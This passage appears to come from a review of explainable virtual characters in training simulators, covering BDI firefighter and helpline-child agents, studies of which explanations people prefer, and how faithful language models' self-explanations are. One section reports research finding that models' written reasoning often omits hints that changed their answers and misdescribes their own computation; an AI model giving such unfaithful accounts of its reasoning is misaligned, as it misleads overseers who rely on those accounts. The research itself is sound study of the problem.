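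His belief that there is a fire does fairly well on this test, because he derives it from what he perceives and it leads him to use water or foam. His belief that the fire is out does less well, because the program stores it in the same atomic plan in which he uses the foam, without making him look. If the foam failed, he would go on believing that the fire was out until a new observation corrected him. If a trainee asked why he had walked away from a burning house, he would answer that he believed the fire was out. The trainee would assume that he had checked, and might waste time wondering what had fooled him.

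The belief about the victim has a similar oddity. The rule that interrupts the agent's other plans applies whenever he believes there is a victim, so it would apply repeatedly if the belief remained after the rescue. The rescue plan therefore ends by deleting the belief, so "there is no longer a victim" means that the rescue routine has finished.

A programmer can easily fix this by making the firefighter inspect the house before he stores the belief. People also assume that their actions have worked, so the label isn't absurd even without the fix. But someone has to check each label against how the program acquires, uses and discards the item it describes. Using one model for behaviour and explanation does not replace this check, and the trainee cannot do it because they see only the English sentence.

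### A true answer that misleads

An explanation can mislead the trainee even if it cites the beliefs and goals that produced the action and labels them accurately. The Dutch group found an example in its own firefighter agent. He believes there is a fire and sets off for the house to put it out, but then sees a victim and abandons the fire to start the rescue. When a trainee asks in the review why he went to the house, he answers that he wanted to extinguish the fire.

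This is true, and a log of his goals would confirm it. But a trainee watching a replay that clearly shows the victim may conclude from the answer that the firefighter had not noticed anyone.

The group's rule for actions that could serve two goals is to cite the beliefs that decided between them, but this does not solve the problem. If the program uses the beliefs he held after he saw the victim, it will answer that he went to the house because there was a victim and victims come first. That is false, because he knew of no victim when he set off. If it uses the beliefs he held when he set off, it gives the true but misleading answer about the fire.

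In the group's suggested complete answer, the character went to the house to extinguish the fire, his goal then changed, and going there was also useful for saving the victim. A log of his goals, his beliefs and when they changed could supply all of this. A defender can therefore argue that the model is sound and only the selection needs work. For example, the program could mention the change whenever the character dropped the goal behind an action before the trainee paused the replay.

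That would fix this case but not every case, because what an answer suggests depends on what the listener already believes. Suppose two commanders hear "I went to the house to extinguish the fire". One knew nothing about a victim, and the answer tells him what he wanted to know. The other had radioed five minutes earlier that someone was trapped inside, and he takes the answer as an admission that the firefighter ignored him, though the message may never have got through. To give the second commander a better answer, the program would have to know what he had said and what he was likely to conclude, and the firefighter's goal hierarchy doesn't contain that information.

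### Faithful to the program, but not to the profession

When trainees ask why a character went into a house, they want to know why a firefighter would go in, but a faithful explanation describes why the program made the character do it. Harbers and colleagues openly accept this difference and say their models need not resemble human reasoning, as long as they generate useful explanations.

Suppose experienced crew leaders choose foam after one look at the scene, without listing water and foam as options. The agent, which does check both, would correctly report that it used foam because no water was available. A trainee would be mistaken to take this accurate account of the program as a description of how crew leaders think.

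An explanation can also be instructive without being faithful. A character might follow a fixed script while an experienced officer records a commentary on why a firefighter would take each step. The commentary would be unfaithful, since the script contains no reasons, but a trainee could learn a great deal about firefighting from it. The trainee could not learn from it why this particular character had ignored an order, such as whether the character had misheard.

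The gap matters more when the character's motives are open to dispute. Volunteers at children's helplines can practise with Lilobot, a simulator in which they chat by text with a virtual child. The child has been bullied at school, and a BDI model determines how the child responds. In *Interactive Simulation-Based Learning Tools for Training Children’s Helpline Counsellors*, Al Owayyed (2026) added explicit values to this model. One child, Lilo, values power and achievement, so he wants to hit the bullies back.

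Al Owayyed describes the model as a simplified picture of how children decide, intended to help with training, and does not claim that children of a particular age reason this way. He also warns that a child who values power might do many things other than hit back, so training with such characters could reinforce stereotypes. Making the explanations faithful to the model does not prevent this. A program that correctly explains that Lilo wants to hit back out of a wish for power makes explicit a stereotype that the behaviour alone would only have implied.

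People may also read a character's behaviour in ways its designers did not intend. In an experiment with 193 participants, the value people most often identified in Lilo was self-direction, which the designers had not deliberately given the child. Al Owayyed suggests that the wish to hit back made Lilo seem independent. Readers can check the model to see which value the designers used, but it can't show that power explains the behaviour of a real child like Lilo better than self-direction does.

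Explaining a character's motives may make it less lifelike. One version of the simulator added feedback that described the child's state in terms of values. Participants rated the child in this version slightly less believable (1.34 on average) than the child in the version with values but no such feedback (1.48), though the difference is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Al Owayyed suggests that the child may have seemed less believable because the feedback put into words thoughts that a real child would struggle to express.

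### When a language model plays the character

A language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far. If a language model plays the firefighter, the same network produces both his words during the exercise and his explanation in the review, so in one sense the model is completely shared. But unlike an agent built on a goal hierarchy, the program has no labelled entry for the belief that there is a victim and no log of the rule that led him into the house. When the trainee asks why he went in, the network generates more text, and nothing in that process ensures that this text describes the computation that produced the earlier text.

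Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. One series of steps estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method also gives 95, but the model had not used it.

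#### Tests of written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more plausibly faithful than an account written afterwards, because it can influence the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested its faithfulness by adding hints to questions and looking at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning often did not mention the hint.

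Such a test could exaggerate the problem, since ordinary questions don't come with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined standard test questions without hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

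Researchers have also altered the reasoning itself to see whether the result changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which they cut it short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. The logic is similar to Debrief's. If a model gives the same answer after researchers remove most of its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on the part they removed.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests explanations by changing the situation. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report and interprets this as generous. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the interpretation changes, and leave it out otherwise. The paper describes this test as a substitute, because nobody can directly determine which factors caused the decision without access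 to the internal computation.

#### Evidence that self-explanations carry information

More encouragingly, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations help observers predict what the model will do. The observers were other language models, which made predictions with and without the explanations. The explanations of every model tested improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

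*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain a decision by editing the input so that their own decision would change, then checked whether it did. Across tasks and model families, each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the success rate. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the evidence people considered important.

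The two papers' findings on model size differ somewhat. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the six Qwen 3 models improved steadily with size, but commercial models showed no clear trend, and the paper suggests that size stops mattering above a modest level of ability. Both findings could be right, since the papers use different tests. A gain of 12 points per doubling also cannot continue indefinitely, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

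An explanation can do well on both tests by fitting a model's behaviour, even if it misdescribes the process behind that behaviour. The results are therefore evidence of faithfulness to the behaviour, but not necessarily to the process. The account of carrying the 1 is an extreme example, since it would let an observer correctly predict the network's answer to 36 plus 59, which is 95, and probably its answers to many similar sums, although the network worked in another way.

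An explanation that fits behaviour may still be valuable to a trainee. If a firefighter played by a language model says that he entered the house because he heard a cry, and he would have stayed outside without it, the trainee has learned something useful about him. A developer could check this by rerunning the scene without the cry. With a well-built goal hierarchy, by contrast, a log can show the trainee that the belief *someone is inside* was in the rule that sent him in.

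Rerunning a scene is also harder with a language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. The firefighter might therefore fail Debrief's check on the unaltered situation by chance, so a developer would have to run each version of the scene many times and compare how often he went in. The paper also warns that asking a model to explain its decisions may influence those decisions, so requiring the firefighter to state a reason with every action might change how he acts.

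### Joining a language model to a BDI agent

Some training simulators use a language model to generate the character's lines but still give the character a written description of its psychology. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes a virtual patient by Wang and colleagues for people learning cognitive behavioural therapy. The developers wrote a description of how the patient thinks and instructed the language model to act accordingly. Trainees try to infer this description from the conversation and can then compare their version with the original.

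The comparison gives trainees something definite to check their ideas against. But the description is an instruction that a language model may follow closely in one reply and loosely in the next. The comparison therefore shows trainees what the developers asked for, but not whether that instruction produced a particular reply.

Al Owayyed and colleagues gave the BDI model more control when they added a language model to Lilobot. A trainee's message goes through these steps:

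1. The language model compares the message with examples of things trainees say and tries to match it to an intent, such as asking how the child feels.
2. The BDI model updates the child's beliefs. Being asked about feelings, for instance, strengthens the child's belief that the trainee can be trusted.
3. The BDI model selects a type of response, which comes with four example sentences.
4. The language model writes a reply that resembles the examples and fits the conversation.

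If the language model can't match the message to an intent, it skips the BDI model's usual selection and writes a reply without examples. Al Owayyed and colleagues call this the bypass.

For a message that takes the normal route, an explanation based on the BDI model is probably faithful about why the child became more open or more guarded. It is less likely to be faithful about the details, because the language model chooses the words and could add a fear or a wish that the BDI model doesn't contain. If a trainee asked why the child had mentioned being afraid of a teacher, the child's recorded beliefs might not include the reason.

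An explanation can be faithful even when the program has misunderstood the trainee's message. For example, if a trainee asks a sympathetic question and the language model classes it as unwanted advice, the simulated child trusts the trainee less, and the program's explanation is that the trainee gave advice too early. The trainee knows they gave no advice, but the explanation correctly describes what happened in the program and reveals the misunderstanding. In a small test with twelve messages containing fourteen intents, the language model recognised all fourteen intents and the older rule-based system recognised twelve.

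The bypass is a more serious problem, because no recognised intent has updated the child's beliefs and no selected response guides the reply. An explanation that cited a change in trust would then describe a change that hadn't happened. When three helpline experts tried the system, the bypass handled 5 of their 78 messages, or about 6%. Al Owayyed takes this as evidence that the BDI model still controls most decisions. He did not analyse how often the bypass was used in the main experiment, where 37 people tried both versions of the simulator.

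Those 37 people rated how believable and engaging the child was and what they thought of the child, and 26 of them preferred the version with the language model. The researchers used Llama 3.2, a lightweight model, because of limits on their server. The three experts commented on the system's training value and appreciated feedback that used the BDI model to explain the child's thinking. Neither the ratings nor the interviews tested whether the explanation of a particular reply gave its actual cause.

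Such a test would not be difficult to run. A researcher could take replies from the normal route, restore the child's state from just before each one, remove the belief that the explanation cites, and have the system reply several times to the same message. If the child is just as guarded without the belief, the explanation was probably wrong. For replies from the bypass, developers could record that the BDI model had not selected them and prevent the program from explaining them as if the model had.

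## Which explanations instructors, experts and novices prefer

A goal hierarchy usually contains several true explanations of the same action, and a log of the agent's decisions can't show which one a trainee should hear. The Dutch group put this question to navy instructors, people who knew nothing about leading a fire crew, and people who knew how to make pancakes.

### What a study of explanations can measure

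Take the firefighter's answer "I used foam because no water was available". Researchers could investigate at least five things about it:

- Rated usefulness: whether people call the answer useful, or choose it over other answers.
- Felt understanding: whether they believe they now understand the firefighter.
- Tested understanding: whether they can answer a question that has a right answer, such as what he would have done with a working hydrant.
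- Skill gained: whether they lead the next exercise better.
- Faithfulness: whether the lack of water really made the program select foam. An engineer can check this in the log without any trainees.

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a trainee who likes a short, confident explanation may feel that they understand the firefighter but still predict his next move wrongly. The Dutch group's three studies measured preference and rated usefulness, and the group separately tested its agents in negotiation and teamwork. Working models of the characters generated all the explanations, so every option cited a belief or goal that the model contained, and the options differed in which one they cited.

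### Navy instructors and a fire on board

The eight participants in the first study were instructors of the Royal Netherlands Navy. Each played the shipboard fire scenario as Officer of the Watch. They then received a list of twelve actions by characters in the scenario and explained each one in the way they thought would help trainees most.

Harbers and colleagues counted the elements in these explanations, where an element is a single fact, goal or similar item. Of the 88 explanations, 62 contained one element and 26 contained two. The researchers could classify every element as a belief (52) or a goal (62), though they do not claim this is the only way to classify them.

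For each of the same twelve actions, the instructors then chose which of four ready-made explanations they considered most useful for trainees. The options were the goal one or two levels above the action (G+1 and G+2) and the beliefs one or two levels above it (B+1 and B+2).

| Type of action | G+1 | G+2 | B+1 | B+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *all*: one of several steps in any order (3 actions) | 33% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
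| *seq*: one of several steps in a fixed order (9 actions) | 51% | 21% | 28% | 0% |

The top row summarises only 24 choices, so the 4% is a single choice. The instructors agreed fairly often. At least three-quarters of them chose the same explanation for five of the actions, and at least half did so for six more.

They also suggested that when an action has important consequences for other characters, the explanation should include those characters' perspectives, which none of the four options covered (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, *A Study into Preferred Explanations of Virtual Agent Behavior*, 2009).

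### Novices and a fire in a house

Instructors have to imagine what would help a trainee, so the group ran a second study with newcomers, who can say what helps them. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010) describes this study of twenty people unfamiliar with the job of a leading firefighter. They received a briefing about a house fire and a list of sixteen actions by the leading firefighter. For each action, they chose the explanation most useful for understanding his task. The researchers did not ask them to write explanations, since novices can't be expected to explain an expert's actions well.

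The options were the same as the instructors' except that Gnext, the goal or action that comes next, replaced B+2. The percentages are rounded.

| Type of action | G+1 | G+2 | B+1 | Gnext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *all* (5 actions) | 25% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
| *one*: a choice between alternatives (4 actions) | 8% | 8% | 85% | 0% |
| *seq* (4 actions) | 43% | 14% | 34% | 10% |
| *if*: a step that depends on a condition (3 actions) | 2% | 2% | 97% | 0% |

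The novices overwhelmingly chose beliefs to explain *one* and *if* actions, perhaps because the goals behind these actions are easier to guess. For example, anyone who sees a firefighter spraying foam at a burning house can guess that he wants to put the fire out, but not that there is no water.

### People who can make pancakes

For the third study, Broekens and colleagues picked an everyday task so that they could easily find people who counted as experts. Thirty people who knew how to make pancakes read about a virtual cook and explained eleven of its actions as they would to a student cook. They then rated ready-made explanations of the same actions for naturalness and usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw only one type of explanation, with ten people per type. The researchers excluded one action, so the table shows the average usefulness ratings for the other ten.

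| Type of explanation | *all* (3 actions) | *one* (3 actions) | *seq* (4 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G+1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| B+1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Gnext | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Harbers and colleagues describe the highest score for each type of action as above "the average of 2.5", but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3. The best explanation scored slightly above 3 for *all* actions, exactly 3 for *one* actions, and slightly below 3 for *seq* actions. Six of the nine averages are below 3. The cooks evidently found most of these explanations mediocre, perhaps because each contained only one belief or goal.

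At the end, the participants saw the cook's whole goal hierarchy and marked the beliefs and goals they would use to explain each action. They marked 1.7 elements on average, or 1.5 without one participant who marked far more than the others. The instructors' written explanations had averaged 1.3 elements. People in both studies used one or two elements, although they were free to use more.

### Why novices chose beliefs and experts chose goals

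The instructors and the cooks preferred explanations that gave goals, while the novices preferred ones that gave beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, Malle found that beliefs are usually more specific to the person acting, and harder to infer, than goals. Novices may therefore learn more from a belief, while experts may not realise how easily trainees can work out the goal. Second, experts may pay more attention to what a character is doing overall.

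If experts misjudge what newcomers can work out, designers should follow the newcomers' preferences. But if experts prefer explanations that give the goal because they see how the whole job fits together, trainees may need to learn the goal even if they would rather hear the belief. Harbers and colleagues point out that the instructors could be expected to know what helps trainees, since they had teaching experience as well as expertise.

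The studies can't show which reason is right, or even that expertise caused the difference. The task also changed, from a fire on a ship to a house fire to cooking. The instructors had played the scenario, while the others had only read or heard about it. The instructors and novices chose among four explanations, but the cooks rated one type without seeing the others.

The mix of actions also changed, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between instructors and novices. Across all their actions, the novices chose a belief about 64% of the time and the instructors about 25%. But seven of the novices' sixteen actions were of the *one* and *if* types, where beliefs were most popular, and the instructors' list contained neither type. On *seq* actions the two groups were close, with novices choosing beliefs 34% of the time and instructors 28%. Applying the novices' percentages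 for each type to the instructors' mix of three *all* and nine *seq* actions lowers the novices' overall figure to about 38% and reduces the gap from 39 percentage points to 13. Most of the remaining gap comes from the *all* actions, for which the instructors made only 24 choices.

The cooks' preferences are harder to reconcile with the novices'. For *one* actions, novices chose the belief 85% of the time, whereas cooks who saw goals rated them higher than other cooks rated beliefs. The type of action can't explain this difference, but expertise, the task or the way participants answered might. A better test would give experts and novices the same scenario, actions and options.

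### The guidelines and the evidence for them

Harbers and colleagues based their default of B+1 with G+1 on these results, though they describe the studies as exploratory and the evidence as inconclusive.

The recommendation to combine a belief with a goal is the weakest part. The instructors and novices could choose only single elements, so their choices show that B+1 and G+1 were each popular but not that anyone wanted both. The support for combining them comes mainly from the last part of the pancake study, where participants often marked both a belief and a goal. Broekens and colleagues concluded from those choices that every action seemed to need at least one element in addition to the goal above it. But the selections averaged 1.5 elements, so many must have contained only one. The instructors' 26 two-element explanations are also weak support, because the two elements could both be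 goals or both be beliefs.

#### Cycling to the shop

Harbers and colleagues recommend replacing G+1 with G+2 when an action is one of several alternatives. The agent that cycles to the shop would then cite its goal of buying ingredients (G+2) instead of the intermediate goal of going to the shop (G+1).

The example is persuasive, but the studies provide little evidence for the rule. For *one* actions, the novices chose G+1 and G+2 only 8% of the time each. The cooks never rated G+2, and of the three types they saw, they gave G+1 the best score for these actions, an average of 3.0. Broekens and colleagues drew a somewhat different lesson from the same pancake study, recommending that explanations either use an intermediate goal that is meaningful in itself or cite more elements, such as the belief above the action, the belief above its goal, and the goal itself.

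#### Steps that prepare for the next phase

The other exception concerns *all* actions whose goal is itself one step in a sequence. For example, a cook might first make batter, adding flour, milk and eggs in any order, and then fry it. To explain adding the eggs, Harbers and colleagues would add Gnext to the default, so the cook would mention the frying as well as the batter. They base this recommendation on the pancake study, where ten people gave Gnext an average score of 3.4 for three such actions. The novices in the house-fire study chose Gnext in only 9% of their choices for *all* actions, though unlike the people in the pancake study, they were comparing it with other explanations.

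Broekens and colleagues also suggested a rule for explaining actions that begin a new phase: cite the goal above the action and the belief that activated that goal. This would improve the firefighter's explanation of why it walked to the house at the start of a rescue. The default explanation is "I was not there yet, and I wanted to save the victim", whereas this rule gives "There was a victim, and I wanted to save them". The belief in the second explanation is B+2, which the navy instructors chose only once, but they never saw it combined with a goal.

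### Testing the combination directly

Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) later compared single and combined explanations in a much larger study, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*. They asked 468 people to rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot on a scale from 1 to 7. For each action, a participant saw one of four types of explanation: a belief, a goal, both, or a baseline that only restated the action. For example, the belief explanation for preparing a meal was that it was close to the usual mealtime. Each participant saw seven explanations of each type, and the type shown for a given action varied between participants, so no type had the advantage of easier actions.

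Explanations that gave both a belief and a goal received the highest usefulness ratings overall. Kopecka and colleagues had registered this prediction before collecting the data. Their result is far better evidence for the default of B+1 with G+1 than anything in the three original studies, although it concerns a household robot rather than training.

Adding a goal to a belief did not help in every study. Participants in Winikoff and Sidorenko's survey imagined that a phone assistant had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home, when they usually walked or cycled, and ranked five explanations. Beliefs alone and beliefs with a goal ranked lowest, with no significant difference between them. People most preferred beliefs together with a valuing, in this case that the bus was faster than walking and that the assistant believed speed mattered most to the user.

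Each of these elements made an explanation more likely to be preferred, but the valuing had by far the largest effect, multiplying the odds about elevenfold. This makes sense when the assistant is choosing between available alternatives. The belief that money is available shows that the bus was possible, and the goal of catching the bus is obvious from the ticket, but neither explains why the assistant chose the bus over letting the user walk.

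Winikoff and Sidorenko also object to limiting explanations to a single element, as the Dutch group's algorithms did. In their survey, the most preferred explanation was longer than two of the others, but the longest one, which added the goal and a statement that the ticket was needed for the bus, ranked below it.

### Children, parents and a robot

Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, compared goals and beliefs as explanations at a camp for children with type 1 diabetes. Nineteen children aged 8 to 11 and nineteen parents watched a small humanoid robot describe nine things it had done to support a fictional boy called Jimmy. After each description, the robot offered two explanations, the belief and the goal directly above the action, and the listeners had to choose the one that better helped them understand the action.

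In one case, the robot told Jimmy to take dextrose, a sugar, because his blood sugar was low. The belief behind this action was that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal was to teach him to cope.

Children and parents both preferred goals. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median parent for seven, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). Kaptein suggests that adults may care more about the purpose of instruction, or that children may be more motivated to see things from the robot's point of view, which makes its beliefs easier to follow. Only the children were patients whom such a robot would teach, though Kaptein regards age as the only relevant difference between the groups because they were families dealing with the same disease.

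Kaptein connects his results to the Dutch studies. Both groups knew a lot about diabetes, so their preference for goals fits the pattern of experts preferring goals. The study could not test that pattern, because it included nobody who was new to the disease.

### Explanations of surprising actions

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 students and academics about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In one scenario, the user tells it to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is standing nearer to the table, but it ignores the cups and goes to open the dishwasher first. Participants rated the usefulness of six explanations in each scenario:

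| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same circumstances and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

The low score for the goal is compatible with Kaptein's result because a user who has just ordered the robot to clear the table already knows its high-level goal. Kaptein's listeners had not given the robot any orders, so they could learn something new from hearing that its goal was to teach Jimmy. Both results fit the suggestion that people value what they can't work out for themselves, and neither shows that goals or beliefs are better in general.

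The participants also wanted explanations mainly when they were surprised. The odds that they wanted one were 3.3 times higher with each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise. Wang and colleagues therefore had their robot predict which actions would surprise its user. Such predictions are less necessary in an after-action review, because trainees can ask about whatever surprised them.

A surprised trainee often has an alternative in mind, and an explanation can be shorter if it addresses only that alternative. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes an agent that fetched its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six elements, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent preferred the kitchen's coffee to the shop's. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two elements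 remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

Winikoff had 104 people each compare full and contrastive explanations in six scenarios, which involved a rescue drone and a pancake robot based on the one from the Dutch study. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where participants preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suspects that participants had not thought of tossing it.

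#### Preference and other effects

Winikoff's participants first worked through the scenarios in three groups, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and then compared the explanations. The group with contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than the group with full ones, although the two groups rated the quality of their explanations about equally. The contrastive group also felt that they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios, which could be chance. Winikoff did not test how well participants actually understood the systems.

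Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or too complex.

Kaptein found a similar result with children aged 6 to 14 who used a diabetes-support system for two and a half to three months. The system suggested what to do next, such as playing a quiz or watching a video. It alternated between explaining its suggestions in terms of its reasoning, explaining them with emotions, and not explaining them. The children followed the suggestions more often when the system gave no explanation. According to Winikoff, Kaptein and his co-workers speculated that the explanations may have told the children things they already knew.

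## Whether explanations improve understanding, teamwork or learning

A trainee can like an explanation without doing any better in the next exercise. Researchers have often assumed that explanations help trainees learn. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, for example, states as fact that trainees learn more when they understand why virtual characters act as they do. In *Self-Explaining Agents in Virtual Training*, an early description of her project, Harbers had named the effects on learning as something to investigate, but most of the studies that followed measured something else.

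### What the early developers tested

US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief in formative evaluations, which developers use to improve an unfinished system. The pilots wanted to question Debrief's own statements, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs. He considered the program's English its weakest point, but the pilots didn't much mind it. They mainly wanted to know how the simulated pilot was thinking.

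Johnson reported that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance and for building confidence in it. He gave no scores and did not report how many pilots took part. Confidence is a poor measure by itself, because a convincing explanation can raise it whether or not the agent deserves it. The later VISTA trial avoided this problem by including recorded missions with known mistakes, so its twelve participants' judgements could be right or wrong. Johnson's naval pilots were experts checking a program's tactics, so their reactions are weak evidence of whether a novice would learn tactics from Debrief.

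The Army Research Institute evaluated Full Spectrum Command, the game for infantry captains, more formally in 2003, with 54 officers on the captains' course at Fort Benning. Half played the game in addition to their normal course work, and the others did only the course work. Each officer then commanded a company in a different simulation, where the researchers assessed how well the officers adapted their decisions. Flaws in the procedure confounded the comparison, so the evaluation couldn't establish whether the game had improved anyone's decisions.

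Van Lent and colleagues also report that, among the officers who had played the game, 88% called its fidelity excellent or adequate, 60% thought it had high training value, and 18% thought it had little or none. If only the officers assigned to the game answered, there were about 27 of them, and the 18% is about five people.

The officers ranked their own soldiers' behaviour as the most important area of fidelity and the enemy's behaviour as the second most important. Van Lent and colleagues infer that players watched the simulated soldiers closely and mostly found them acceptable. This is plausible, but the 88% refers to the fidelity of the whole game, not only the soldiers' behaviour.

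The reported results included nothing about the explainer. Even a sound comparison couldn't have shown what it contributed, because one half had the game and the explainer and the other half had neither. A test of the explainer would have both halves play the game, with the menu of questions switched off for one half. Van Lent and colleagues planned a separate study of whether the explainer met its users' needs. They also wanted to examine which explanations are common in after-action reviews of live and simulated exercises.

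Beal (2009) wrote in *Exploring the Use of a Multiplayer Game to Train Infantry Company Commanders* that leaders and instructors on the captains' course had had limited success with training games on personal computers. The course still needed something like them, because captains had plenty of opportunity to plan missions but most lacked the resources to carry one out in the field.

Core and colleagues planned to evaluate their explainer and automated tutor with the Army Research Institute. Their prototype already contained a possible measure of success, an "ideal investigation" for each mistake worth discussing, which lists the questions whose answers contain the lesson. In the failed negotiation with Doctor Perez, the questions are why the negotiation failed and why the doctor's solidarity with the captain decreased. The second question appears in the menu only after the trainee has asked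 how the doctor's solidarity was affected. If the trainee hasn't asked the second question after several turns, the tutor tells them to.

Researchers could therefore have counted how many trainees found the cause without the tutor's help. This would have measured how well trainees investigate, a useful skill in an after-action review, but not how well they negotiate. A trainee who discovers why the doctor lost trust may still make the same mistake with the next doctor.

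Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer later wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had empirically evaluated these systems' explanations. This is slightly too strong for Debrief, whose developer had at least watched pilots use it and changed it as a result. But none of these evaluations had compared people who received a system's explanations with people who did not.

### Moving coloured blocks with a software partner

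The Dutch group made such a comparison in a study of teamwork, *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues expected explanations to help people plan around what a software partner was doing and intended to do. They also expected that people who could follow the partner's reasoning might trust it more, and so be more willing to act on what it reported.

They used a simple computer game called BlocksWorld for Teams, in which a person and an agent have to deliver six coloured blocks to a drop zone in a set order, as fast as possible. The blocks lie in several rooms, and players can see a room's blocks only from inside it. They can't see each other, but they can send messages. Each player can carry only one block, and only one player at a time can enter a room. A team that coordinates badly loses time, for example when both players search the same room or fetch the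 same block.

The agent was a BDI program written in GOAL. One of its rules can be put into English as follows:

- If the agent has the goal of delivering the sequence of blocks,
- and it believes that it is free to start something,
- and it knows of no block that it can pick up now,
- and nobody has checked the next room or is checking it,
- then it adopts the goal of checking that room.

In both versions of the game, the agent reported what it saw and what it did, with messages such as "I'm going to Room C1". In the version with explanations, it added the goal of the action, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block". The agent followed the same program in both versions and sent updates equally often, so only the content and length of the messages differed.

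Sixteen people, with an average age of 27, played both versions. Half started with the explaining agent and half with the other, so that practice would not favour either version. Harbers and colleagues told participants that the agent might search in the wrong places or ignore their messages, but would not lie. After each version, participants rated statements about the game from 1 to 7.

| Measure | With explanations | Without explanations | p |
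|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the task | 596 seconds | 593 seconds | 0.95 |
| The agent performed effectively | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.36 |
| We performed effectively as a team | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.41 |
| I had a good idea of what the agent was doing | 6.1 | 5.1 | 0.030 |
| I understood the reasons behind its behaviour | 5.9 | 5.7 | 0.65 |
| The agent gave too little information | 1 of 16 people | 10 of 16 people | |

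The study did not find that explanations made the teams faster. Harbers and colleagues thought a larger study was unlikely to change this, since the two averages were so close. But with only sixteen people, the estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of nearly a minute and a half either way, on a task that took about ten minutes. The explanations could therefore have made teams faster or slower by enough to matter without the study detecting it.

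#### Knowing what and knowing why

When the agent explained itself, participants had a better idea of what it was doing but did not report significantly better understanding of its reasons, even though the explanations consisted of reasons. This is probably because the goal in each explanation served as a description of the agent's current task. Someone who reads "I'm going to Room C1" doesn't know whether the agent is searching or collecting a block. Adding "to search for an orange block" tells them which, but explains little about why the agent is searching there. Participants could already see which colours the team still needed.

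The result is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because Harbers and colleagues tested seven ratings, three of performance and four of understanding. If the explanations had no effect and the ratings were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The answers about the amount of information are more convincing. Ten participants wanted more information from the agent that did not explain itself, and one wanted more from the agent that did. Nobody thought either agent gave too much. But the explaining agent's messages were longer, and no version of the game had equally long messages without reasons, so participants may have wanted reasons in particular or just more detail.

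Harbers and colleagues also compared the participants' ratings of performance with the teams' actual performance. They found several negative correlations and concluded that people had judged performance badly. However, they measured performance in seconds, so lower numbers are better, and they do not say whether they correlated the ratings directly with the times. If they did, a negative correlation means that people gave higher ratings to faster teams, which is good judgement. The significant correlations for the agent (−0.50) and the team (−0.55) in the version with explanations would then be evidence in favour of explaining.

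#### Why the teams were no faster

Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanations had no effect on speed. Reading the longer messages may have used up the time that better coordination saved. Luck in finding blocks also affected the results, and some participants confused similar colours, such as yellow and light green. Several participants correctly assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, so the explanations had no false expectation to correct. Harbers and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with a less capable partner, such as a colour-blind agent, whose limitations people would have to discover.

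They also suspect that the task was too simple, since people could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions, and that goals alone were not informative enough. The rule for checking rooms supports the second suspicion, because it includes a belief that the agent never mentioned, namely that there is no known block to pick up. If a participant has told the agent about an orange block in Room A1 but the agent has failed to process the message, "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block" only hints at a problem, whereas "I am going to Room B3 because I don't know where an orange block is" shows that the agent lacks the information. The novices in the house-fire study had likewise preferred explanations that gave beliefs when an action depended on a choice or a condition.

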